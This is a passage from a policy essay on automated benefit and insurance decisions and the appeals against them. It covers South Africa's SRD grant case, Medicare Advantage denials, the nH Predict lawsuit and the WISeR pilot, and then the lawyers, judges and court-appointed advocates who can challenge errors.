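The Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around social security, brought the case in July 2023. The Socio-Economic Rights Institute represented them. Seventy-nine people described their experiences in sworn statements, but no individual applicant was a party to the case. The two organisations took on the risk of losing, as campaign groups sometimes do when one person's stake is too small to justify a lawsuit.

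The litigants challenged the rules themselves, so the court did not have to decide whether SASSA had misread any particular bank account. A person who won an individual appeal would have recovered R370 and faced the same check the next month.

Twala accepted that a government handing out public money needs safeguards against fraud, but he held that they must be reasonable. SASSA's were not, in his view:

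- Many poor people have no smartphone or internet access, and applicants for other grants can go to an office. The government had suggested borrowing a phone from a relative or, in rural areas, the local chief.
- Both sides agreed that the databases were unreliable, and the government had not answered the applicants' sworn accounts of wrong refusals.
- The bank check ignored the reason for a deposit. SASSA's own reports had called it a "blunt instrument".

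He also found that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money. Officials had estimated that 18.3 million people were in need but budgeted for far fewer.

On 23 January 2025 the judge ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He defined income as regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular payments that the person has a legal right to receive. He struck down both automated checks, along with the R624 limit and the R370 amount, and told the minister to plan increases within four months. He rejected one complaint, ruling that the form could ask about gifts and donations as long as SASSA did not treat them as income.

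Twala deleted "not" from Regulation 6(c), so that it would say an applicant "may" submit new evidence on appeal. He did not think this would be enough on its own, because a hungry person would still have to wait for the appeal.

### The government's defence

The government argues that online forms and automated checks prevent fraud and that nothing else can process claims on this scale. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that the social development department described the bank check as one of its "most effective and accurate mechanisms". The National Treasury says that without some means test, it would be paying people who do not need help. The bank check probably stops many such payments, but it covers only money that goes into an account, so someone with an undeclared cash job can pass it.

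Speed is a stronger argument for automation. Van Eeden told the appeal judges that the system holds about 15 million people and that putting officials in charge of each decision would bring "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026) in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. Even if officials reviewed only appeals, a million a month at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time staff. SASSA could reduce this workload by disregarding one-off transfers automatically, or by asking for evidence only when a single deposit decides the case.

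The Treasury also says it cannot afford to pay many more people. It estimated that the wider changes would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, compared with about R250 billion for all social grants in 2024. Most of the argument about affordability concerned a larger grant and a higher income limit. Letting applicants explain money such as the sister's R700 in the example would cost far less, although successful appeals would add recipients.

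For the narrower question of what counts as income, the Treasury gave a figure of R60 billion. The judgment describes this in one place as an increase and in another as the new total. At R4,440 per person a year, R60 billion would fund grants for 13.5 million people. Adding them to the 8 million existing recipients would exceed the government's own estimate of 18.3 million people in need, so R60 billion is more likely the new total.

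The government's lawyers also pointed to appeals as the remedy for wrong refusals. Shavell's theory supports spending less on first decisions when appeals can correct the mistakes, but these appeals could not correct many of the wrong refusals. The government said it would accept appeals with a wider scope, which would make its argument much stronger.

Twala's order also has a practical weakness, because without the bank and database checks SASSA could rely only on the applicant's declaration and questionnaire. As an alternative, the two organisations had proposed that SASSA report on how it was fixing the bank check and disregard its results until the court was satisfied.

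### Waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal

In March 2025, Twala allowed the government to appeal his whole judgment, citing the case's complexity and public importance. An appeal normally suspends a South African court's orders, so no one has yet benefited from his deletion of the word "not".

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA's offices could not help people "without the means to even buy a cellphone". The government pointed to self-service kiosks, but Brickhill replied that only some offices had them. He called the failure rate of appeals "a massive red flag". The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case to advise the court, argued that people refused by an automated system need individual reasons they can understand. SASSA usually tells applicants that it has identified an alternative source of income, without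 saying which deposit they need to explain.

The court had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has extended the grant to March 2028 but will not finalise a permanent replacement until it has the judgment. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of pressing SASSA to introduce similar bank and database checks for other social grants.

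## Medicare denials that are rarely appealed

In 2024, private insurers in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, turned down 4.1 million requests to pay for care. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those decisions and won about four appeals in five. South Africa's grant applicants appeal often and almost always lose. They get little help, while a Medicare patient often has a hospital or doctor who wants the insurer to pay and has staff to argue the case.

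### Private plans and permission in advance

Medicare covers Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays for their care directly, using regional contractors to process the bills. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a set amount for each member, and the insurers pay for the care. About half of people on Medicare, some 33 million in 2024, are in Medicare Advantage. The insurers must cover whatever traditional Medicare would, but they keep more of the money if they spend less on care.

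Prior authorisation is a requirement to get approval before treatment. Almost all Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays, nursing facilities and chemotherapy. It can stop doctors from billing for unnecessary care, but it can also delay or prevent care that patients need.

The latest full figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, a health policy research organisation. KFF also gives figures for the few services that needed approval in traditional Medicare, where the last comparable appeals data are from 2022.

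| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 52.8 million | 260,986 |
| Denied, fully or partly | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Appeal rate | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Overturn rate | 80.7% | 28.7% |

Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal data do not show which denials involved it. A bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report that.

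Insurers have also begun posting prior authorization figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures and found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of non-urgent requests and overturned 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The insurers did not have to report how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate an appeal rate from these figures.

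### How many of the denials were wrong

For 2024 the calculation is possible. Multiplying the appeal rate by the overturn rate gives the share of all denials that an appeal reversed:

*11.5% × 80.7% = 9.3%.*

Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115. The insurers reversed 93 of those and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885.

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, between 93 and 978 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, or 9.3 to 97.8 percent. The lower figure applies if all 885 unchallenged denials were right, and the higher if all were wrong. Nationally, the range is about 380,000 to 4 million wrong denials.

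Neither extreme is likely, but narrowing the range from the appeal figures requires an assumption about how often the unappealed denials were wrong. If they were wrong half as often as the appealed ones, about 450 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. The same data could also support a much lower estimate from an insurer or a much higher one from a patients' group.

Appealed denials are not a random sample. A doctor's office is more likely to appeal when the patient's records are strong, when a lot of money is at stake or when it has won an appeal against the same insurer before. That would leave weaker cases among the 885 unappealed denials, as Shavell's model of appeals predicts. But a patient with a strong case can be too ill to pursue it. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed about 70 percent of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

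Comparing groups of patients does not settle whether low appeal rates mean that only the strongest cases are appealed, because the groups differ in too many other ways. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 19.6 percent of denials for ambulance services that drove patients to regular appointments were appealed, and 26.3 percent of those appeals succeeded. For medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs, the appeal rate was only 1.5 percent and the overturn rate was 63.9 percent, as one would expect if equipment suppliers appealed only their best cases. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, however, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6 percent) and the lowest overturn rate (51.0 percent).

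### Why a reversed denial may not have been a mistake

Some reversed denials may also have been correct when they were made. For example, a doctor might request a spinal injection but forget to attach the scan. The reviewer refuses, the doctor appeals with the scan, and the insurer approves the injection. The first reviewer may have applied the rules correctly to an incomplete file. KFF gives missing paperwork as one possible explanation for the high overturn rate. The figures also count partial reversals, such as when the insurer approves a few more therapy sessions but not all that the doctor wanted.

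Patients wait whether a denial results from missing scans or from a misreading of the coverage rules, but the remedies differ. An insurer can get missing scans by calling the doctor before it denies the request. A reviewer or program that misreads the rules will repeat the mistake until someone corrects it, which granting individual appeals does not do.

A high overturn rate can also mean that the appeal process works. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review appeals more carefully. It may help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47 percent in private Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces,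 neither of which has automatic outside review. South Africa's grant appeals, which excluded new evidence, almost never succeeded.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Many disputed denials concern skilled nursing facilities, where older patients recover after leaving hospital. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that the inspector general examined requests for this care at 19 insurers in June 2024. Together, the insurers denied 12 percent, but individual rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Such a wide range is hard to attribute to patients' health alone, and insurers may also differ in the paperwork they demand.

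UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, is defending a lawsuit about how it made such decisions. The case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program, which is not generative AI, compares a patient with past patients to estimate how long the new patient will need care.

The complaint, filed in November 2023, alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to stop paying for care that patients' own doctors considered necessary. It also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of over 90 percent, but this figure is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The complaint estimates that about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 1,000 denials would produce two appeals and about 1.8 reversals, and the overturn rate doesn't measure whether the other 998 denials were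 correct. The reversals also don't show how much the program contributed to the original decisions.

The plaintiffs may still be right that the program is often wrong. If so few people appeal, an insurer could save money by using bad estimates and rarely have a denial overturned, but the 90 percent figure does not prove that this happened.

UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. It has said that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient will need. The company says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

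Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the state-law claims in 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs pursue claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts, and later confirmed that these cover only breaches of the plan documents, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs say those documents promised that clinicians would make the decisions, so the accuracy of nH Predict's estimates may not determine whether UnitedHealth wins.

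The plaintiffs needed the company's internal records to show whether people or software had made the decisions. UnitedHealth opposed their request in a 50-page filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgment. The lawyers Chipman and Graham (2026) write in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed this because the claims were about whether the insurer had kept its promises. The order took the plaintiffs more than two years of litigation to get, and a patient appealing one denial would have little hope of seeing such records.

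In the summer UnitedHealth asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit expert evidence bearing on whether they can represent everyone affected. None of these rulings decides whether the program was inaccurate or whether UnitedHealth let it replace clinicians.

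Court papers from February 2026 name Carol Clemens and William Hull as plaintiffs. By September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) listed representatives of their estates instead.

### AI reviews in traditional Medicare

In January 2026 the government extended prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired six companies to review requests, each in one state:

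| State | Company |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter |
| New Jersey | Genzeon |
| Ohio | Innovaccer |
| Oklahoma | Humata Health |
| Texas | Cohere Health |
| Washington | Virtix Health |

CMS's *WISeR Provider and Supplier Operational Guide* (2026) lists 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, several kinds of implanted nerve stimulator, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The pilot excludes emergency care.

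CMS encourages the companies to use AI and machine learning, and wants software to approve straightforward requests automatically. But a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal, which CMS calls a "non-affirmation", before the company issues it. The review protects patients only if the clinician actually examines the file. A clinician who sees the software's recommendation first may tend to agree with it, and CMS has not published figures on how often clinicians disagree with the software.

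Doctors can skip prior authorisation, treat the patient and submit the bill. The same company then reviews the records before Medicare pays. The doctor has 45 days to supply them and may not be paid for the treatment.

### What the companies earn from a refusal

The companies earn a percentage of the money that Medicare saves through their reviews. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by taking the average cost of the service in that region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. The companies earn nothing for an approval. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare bills are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

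CMS has tried to make bad refusals unprofitable. A company gets one payment per patient for each service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request, and it pays for every review. It loses the payment if a resubmission or an appeal reverses the refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or end a company's contract.

Some of these penalties are weak. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, show that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5 to 10 percent. A company with poor scores would still receive $180 to $190 for a refusal that normally earns $200. Losing the whole payment after an appeal is a stronger penalty but probably rare. In traditional Medicare in 2022, appeals reversed 1.8 percent of denials (6.4% × 28.7%). At that rate, the company would lose an average of less than $4 per $200 refusal.

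Resubmissions could cost the company much more than appeals because they are easier to make. But a company that considers only money still benefits most when the doctor accepts a refusal, whether or not it was correct.

### An appeal only after treatment

A doctor can resubmit a refused WISeR request without limit and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty, but neither is an appeal. Noridian's *WISeR Connection* (2026), a newsletter for doctors from a regional Medicare contractor, states that "appeals are only allowed on denied claims," and a request made before treatment is not yet a claim.

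To reach the formal appeal process, the doctor has to:

1. give the treatment that the company refused to approve;
2. bill Medicare for it;
3. receive a denial, which is automatic after a refused request;
4. appeal to the regional contractor.

Before treating, the doctor must also warn the patient in writing that Medicare is not expected to pay. A patient who goes ahead after that warning can usually be made to pay if Medicare doesn't. Few people on a pension could take that risk for an implanted nerve stimulator. If neither the patient nor the doctor will take the risk, no claim is filed, so there is no denial to appeal.

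A Medicare Advantage member can appeal the refusal itself before having any treatment. In this respect, the government's own programme protects patients less than the private plans do. WISeR patients can have notice, good reasons for suspicion and the medical records to support them, but a formal challenge, the fourth of the six steps, can still cost them as much as the operation.

### What the released records contain

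EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months. In Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved. CMS refused 22.9 percent of requests under its older prior authorisation programmes in 2024, but those programmes cover different services, so the comparison is rough.

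The companies were supposed to answer requests within three days, but many answers took longer, and one request was pending for 83 days. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve everything until the software worked. Some early approvals are therefore no better evidence of patients' needs than some of the refusals.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced a second release of more than 800 pages in October. The release included letters, described by Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In February, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. CMS had learned that Zyter had sent no decision letters in Arizona. Virtix had sent some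 that were blank or incomplete, and CMS questioned its "denial patterns".

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a late start and said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews. But a doctor who receives a blank letter, or none, doesn't know what evidence to add, so the right to resubmit is of little use.

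Doctors also described patients crying in pain while they waited. These comments came from a feedback form, which people with complaints are more likely to fill in, and the doctors stood to earn money from the procedures. In a survey by the state hospital association, 16 Washington hospitals reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. Hanson notes that the letters do not prove that anyone lost necessary care.

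The records leave the role of AI unclear. Unfinished websites and missing letters are ordinary administrative failures, and would have harmed patients even if clinicians had made every decision without software. EFF had asked for accuracy and bias tests of the companies' programs, and says important questions about those programs remain.

### The government's reasons for the pilot

CMS argues that traditional Medicare has paid too readily for certain treatments. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says some doctors and suppliers provide expensive items, such as skin substitutes, to patients who may not benefit from them. Unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed, and a doctor who gets approval can be fairly confident of payment. From 2026, doctors whose requests the companies regularly approve can earn an exemption.

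An earlier programme that required approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. CMS extended it nationwide after concluding that it had met the requirements on quality and access to care. The letters to WISeR companies are evidence that CMS was supervising them. It found within weeks that letters were missing, set deadlines and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments.

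Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) gave a much worse account of the WISeR pilot, and some called it "horrendous". A House committee approved a ban on funding for the pilot in June, but the Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against considering a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on 11 December 2026.

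### When a hospital or doctor will fight for the patient

Hospitals and large medical practices have most of the advantages that Galanter attributed to repeat players. They keep the records, know the coverage rules and employ people who deal with insurers every day. A clinic with 30 refusals may also be able to see a pattern that a patient with one refusal can't. In Washington, CMS wrote to Virtix after several complaints from providers. Those complaints prompted an inquiry into the company's decisions as a whole, which an individual appeal would probably not have done.

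Doctors decide whether to appeal by looking at their own costs and income. Suppose a clinic makes $150 on an injection, an appeal takes $100 of staff time, and the chance of success is 50 percent. An appeal would bring in $75 on average, so the clinic would lose an average of $25 by appealing. The injection might give the patient months without pain, which would be worth far more than $100, but that benefit doesn't appear in the clinic's accounts. A conscientious doctor may appeal anyway, while a busy one may offer a different treatment that needs no approval.

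A nursing facility can also have less reason to appeal than its patient, who has to find the money or go home if the insurer stops paying. The facility still gets its money if the family pays, and if the family can't, another patient may soon fill the bed.

The incentive to appeal is weaker still where the insurer and the provider are part of the same system. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, and only 1.6 percent of its denials led to an appeal, the lowest rate among the large insurers. Doctors and reviewers there may agree more often about what patients need, or they may settle disagreements informally. Kaiser's doctors may also be reluctant to challenge Kaiser. The published figures cannot distinguish these explanations.

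Even a provider with a strong reason to appeal is seeking payment, which is not always what the patient needs. Doctors are paid for useless procedures as well as useful ones, so they also have a reason to contest correct denials. No provider will appeal an approval that exposes a patient to needless surgery. Only the reviewer has a financial reason to object, which is the strongest argument for having a reviewer. Delay also affects the two differently, since a provider who wins after two months still receives the full fee, but the patient has been in pain all that time.

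Doctors can also respond by requesting fewer services. Researchers at the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, using electronic health records from the two years before the pilot and its first six months. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 percent relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20 percent, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but postponed did not decline, which suggests the approval requirement caused the drop.

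The effect on injections shrank from 21 percent in the first quarter to 9 percent in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the companies wanted or the companies' systems improved. The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Some patients who went without treatment will have had a request refused, but others may have had doctors who never made one, and those patients are not counted in denials or appeals.

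## People who can stand in for a missing opponent

A hospital appeals against a Medicare denial because it wants to be paid. Most people who face a wrong debt or an invented citation have no such ally, so someone else has to challenge the error. That could be a free lawyer, a judge who investigates, the other side's lawyer, a challenger appointed by the court, a campaigning organisation or, increasingly, a chatbot.

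### When the state has to provide a lawyer

American defendants who cannot afford a lawyer have a right to a free one in serious criminal cases, but the Constitution gives no general right to one in civil cases. In *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981), the Supreme Court presumed such a right only where losing the case could cost a person their physical liberty. Someone who could lose benefits, wages or a home usually has to pay for a lawyer or find help from a charity, although some cities now provide lawyers for tenants.

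Even people who face jail may not get a lawyer, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) shows. Michael Turner owed $51.73 a week in child support and had fallen $5,728.76 behind. Neither he nor the child's mother, Rebecca Rogers, had a lawyer at his hearing in January 2008. He told the judge that he had been using drugs, then broke his back, and had applied for disability benefits. In South Carolina, a parent who is unable to pay is not in contempt. The judge didn't ask whether Turner could pay, left that part of the form blank and sentenced him to 12 months in jail.

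All nine justices rejected an automatic right to a lawyer in such cases. Five of them still held that jailing Turner was unlawful, because he had received neither a lawyer nor an adequate substitute. They described four safeguards that could together be enough:

- notice that the ability to pay is the critical question;
- a form that asks for the relevant financial information;
- a chance to respond at the hearing to questions and statements about it;
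- an express finding by the court that the person can pay.

These safeguards cost little and help give people notice, the means to check a decision, and a hearing. A Robodebt letter could have explained that the debt depended on when the person had earned the money, and included a form asking for the dates. Many recipients could then have seen the mistake themselves.

The Court's reasons in Turner v. Rogers for finding a lawyer unnecessary apply less well to disputes with benefit agencies. It considered the ability to pay a fairly simple question, but a fault in a formula can be hard to recognise. It also worried that giving Turner a lawyer when Rogers had none would make the hearing less fair and delay money for the child, but an agency usually has lawyers or trained staff. The Court expressly left open what the Constitution requires when the parent owes the money to the state, or when a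 case is unusually complex.

Turner had finished his sentence long before the Court ruled. Neither he nor Rogers had raised the four safeguards. The federal government suggested them as an outside adviser to the Court, and the dissenters objected to deciding the case on that basis.

### Trials that assigned lawyers by lottery

Measuring how much a lawyer helps is hard because lawyers choose their clients. Suppose they accept 100 claimants with an 80 percent chance of winning and turn away 100 with a 40 percent chance. The represented claimants will win twice as often even if the lawyers add nothing. People who look for a lawyer may also be more determined or better organised than those who don't. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, argue that problems like these make dozens of earlier studies untrustworthy, though not necessarily wrong.

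The researchers avoided the problem by running a lottery. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where supervised law students represent clients, had more requests for help with unemployment benefit appeals than it could meet. From 2008 to 2010 the researchers randomly chose 78 of 207 claimants to receive an offer of representation. The other 129 received contact details for other services, so some of them could have found help elsewhere.

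Of the claimants offered a student lawyer, 76 percent won, compared with 72 percent of the others. The researchers' preferred estimate of the offer's effect ranges from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 9, so chance could easily explain the gap. The offer did delay decisions, which came about 53 days after the first interview in cases with an offer and about 37 days after it in the others. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had been wrongly refused benefits and would eventually win, so for many of them the offer probably meant a longer wait for money.

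The students' work was well regarded, and Greiner and Pattanayak suggest other reasons for the result. People who call a legal aid office may be unusually capable, the hearings may already be manageable without a lawyer, or the disputes may be simple. All three explanations are plausible, given that 72 percent of the comparison group won.

A second trial involved 184 households facing eviction north of Boston. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, compared an offer of full representation with a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who could help with negotiation and mediation at the courthouse. Households offered full representation received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, and those given the referral received about 1.7. Yet 33 percent of the first group kept their homes, compared with 34 percent of the second. In disputes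 about money, the first group saved 1.8 months' rent on average and the second saved 1.6.

Before the lottery, everyone in this trial attended a class or met a legal aid lawyer, and those already sued by a landlord got help with the court forms. The trial therefore compares a lot of help with a little, and it was too small to detect a modest benefit.

The same researchers found a large effect in a different Massachusetts court. In *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who received limited help. In 1972, Stapleton and Teitelbaum published equally mixed results from an experiment in two juvenile courts, which they called "Zenith" and "Gotham".

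| Trial | Outcome measured | Offered full representation | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment appeals | Claimant won | 76% | 72% |
| Evictions, mostly in Housing Court | Tenant kept the home | 33% | 34% |
| Evictions, District Court | Tenant kept the home | About two-thirds | About one-third |
| Juvenile court, "Zenith" | Court found the child delinquent | 40% | 56% |
| Juvenile court, "Gotham" | Court found the child delinquent | No clear difference | No clear difference |

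How a court works may explain much of the disagreement. In the Housing Court, almost every dispute had to go through a court employee called a Housing Specialist, who investigated the facts, answered legal questions and predicted how the judge would rule. Only seven of the 137 eviction cases that reached court had a hearing with evidence. Gotham's juvenile court was also informal, and its judges discouraged lawyers from insisting on their clients' formal rights.

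Active court staff may be able to do much of a lawyer's job, or courts with such staff may prevent lawyers from doing that job. The eviction results fit the second interpretation slightly better, because Housing Court tenants with full representation did about as badly as District Court tenants without it. But the Housing Court lawyers did not select the cases that most needed them, and they avoided confrontational tactics, so the difference between the trials may have little to do with the courts.

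The unemployment and Housing Court trials also leave out the people who drop out earliest. Everyone in the trials had recognised a problem and contacted legal aid, and only one of the 137 eviction cases ended in a judgment against someone who had never come to court. In American debt collection, most cases end in a default judgment. A free lawyer might make more difference to those defendants, but someone would have to reach them first. Even in the Housing Court, where the free lawyer for the day had a desk near the courtroom doors, about 44 percent of the comparison group's court cases went ahead without that lawyer's help.

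None of the trials examined software errors or invented citations. A lawyer may be especially useful against an invented case, which takes minutes to expose with the right database, but much less useful against a formula that the agency refuses to disclose.

### Judges who investigate

In a US Social Security disability hearing, the agency normally sends no lawyer. An administrative law judge, who works for the agency, has to gather the evidence, consider the arguments for and against the claimant, and decide. The Supreme Court accepted this combination of roles in *Richardson v. Perales* (1971).

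These judges are willing to disagree with their colleagues. In recent years they have awarded benefits in roughly half of the cases they decided, usually after the agency had refused the claimant twice. Some of those awards reflect new evidence or worsening health, so not all of them correct mistakes.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 2017 that the chance of success in a typical case could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. It also found that claimants with a representative won benefits at nearly three times the rate of those without one, after adjusting for other differences. Representatives usually get paid only if the claimant wins, so they have good reason to choose strong cases. The figure can't show how many valid claims judges miss when claimants have no representative, but it gives little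 reason to think they miss none.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a more specific duty under a law passed in 2000. It must make reasonable efforts to help a veteran find evidence for a claim, including records held by other parts of the government, and must arrange a medical examination when the decision requires one. This addresses the third step, the means to check, because the agency must try to get documents that the claimant may not know exist.

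Officials who have this duty do not always perform it well. Veterans who lose at the department's own appeal board can go to an independent court. The Supreme Court noted in *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011) that this court had been granting some form of relief in about 79 percent of the cases it decided on the merits. This shows that officials with a legal duty to help had missed many errors that were found once someone else examined the case. It is not the board's overall error rate, because only a minority of veterans get that far.

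An official who investigates can improve the fifth step, the hearing, but only for a person who has already appealed. The official also has to look beyond the computer's output. Judges in Michigan often rejected fraud findings because the agency brought no convincing evidence of intent. South Africa's grant tribunal, by contrast, consulted the same kind of records that had led to the refusal and hardly ever disagreed with the decision.

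### A duty on the lawyer who does appear

Lawyers may not lie to a court, but they can usually leave the other side to find facts that hurt their client. Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which most states base their own rules, makes an exception for "ex parte" proceedings, in which the judge hears from only one side. The lawyer must then disclose every material fact they know that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse." The official commentary gives the example of an urgent request for a restraining order, where no opposing lawyer is there to present the other side.

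That reasoning would apply to many more cases than the rule covers. A tenant who attends court without a lawyer is present, so the proceeding is not ex parte, even if the tenant can't answer any of the legal arguments. In a default case the judge hears only one side, but the absent person had a chance to take part, and the rule does not specify whether that matters.

The rule also covers only facts the lawyer knows. A debt collector's lawyer who has only a balance produced by the creditor's software may not know that it is wrong. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot's citation doesn't know that the case is invented, and Rule 3.3(d) concerns facts, not law. A separate part of Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose binding decisions that directly contradict their argument, but only those they know about.

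Extending the duty to default judgments would be fairly easy to justify. Suppose a creditor's lawyer asks for one knowing that the post office returned two letters addressed to the defendant. The judge would want to know that, and nobody else is there to mention it. A useful version of the duty would also require lawyers to find out how the creditor calculated the balance and to read every case they cite.

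The case for extending the duty to self-represented opponents who do appear is weaker. A landlord's lawyer who had to volunteer every fact that helped the tenant would be working for both sides, and landlords might respond by telling their lawyers less. A narrower duty would avoid most of this problem. The federal trial courts covering New York City already require lawyers to give self-represented opponents copies of cited decisions that are available only in computer databases. If courts applied that requirement to every cited case, lawyers would usually discover an invented one when they tried to print it.

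Even that would not stop a lawyer who trusted the chatbot completely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge ordered the lawyers to supply copies of the missing cases, and they filed text that ChatGPT had made up. A disclosure duty also depends on the honesty of the party that benefits from the error. The Post Office already had to disclose evidence that could help the people it prosecuted, and it failed to.

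### Challengers appointed by the court

Courts can also appoint someone to argue the missing side. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance in the United States, almost never hears from the people under surveillance because they don't know about it. Under a 2015 law, the court keeps a panel of outside advisers with security clearance. A judge must appoint one when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate.

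These advisers can change the result. In 2018 they argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted communications were unlawful, partly because agents were not recording which searches concerned Americans. The court agreed, and in 2019 an appeal court upheld the part of the ruling about recording those searches.

Most requests raise no new legal question, so no adviser sees them. The Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. No outside adviser had taken part. An adviser who read only the applications might still have missed many of the problems, because the contradictory evidence was in the FBI's files.

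Britain's special advocates come closer to representing a person. They are security-cleared barristers who appear in immigration and national security cases where the government relies on secret evidence. An advocate can see that evidence, question the government's witnesses and argue for more disclosure. But after seeing the secret material, the advocate normally cannot discuss the case with the affected person without the court's permission, and asking for it can reveal the defence's thinking to the government.

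A special advocate who has seen the secret evidence can't discuss it with the person who knows the facts. If a secret report places a man in Leeds on a certain Tuesday, he may be able to prove he was in hospital, but his advocate can't ask him. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that special advocates could not make up for this unless the person had enough information to give them effective instructions.

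A similar challenger could be given access to the code and data behind fraud-detection software that an agency keeps secret. This would make the software easier to check, and a technical expert might find a faulty formula without speaking to any claimant. But the challenger would still have to talk to one woman to learn that her deposit was money for her mother's medicine.

A judge also has to realise that a challenger is needed before appointing one. The California appeal court turned to a referee in Kjoller's case only after his own lawyers had found the invented citations and the state's highest court had intervened.

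### Organisations that choose their cases

An organisation can pursue a fault that affects thousands of people even when no single claim is worth the cost. It can choose a client whose case raises the issue clearly, and find another if the government settles with the first, as the lawyers in the Robodebt test cases did. It can also combine many claims, as the 555 claimants in *Bates* did against the Post Office. These methods are the most promising way to get similar cases corrected, which is the sixth step, because the organisation usually wants to change the rule.

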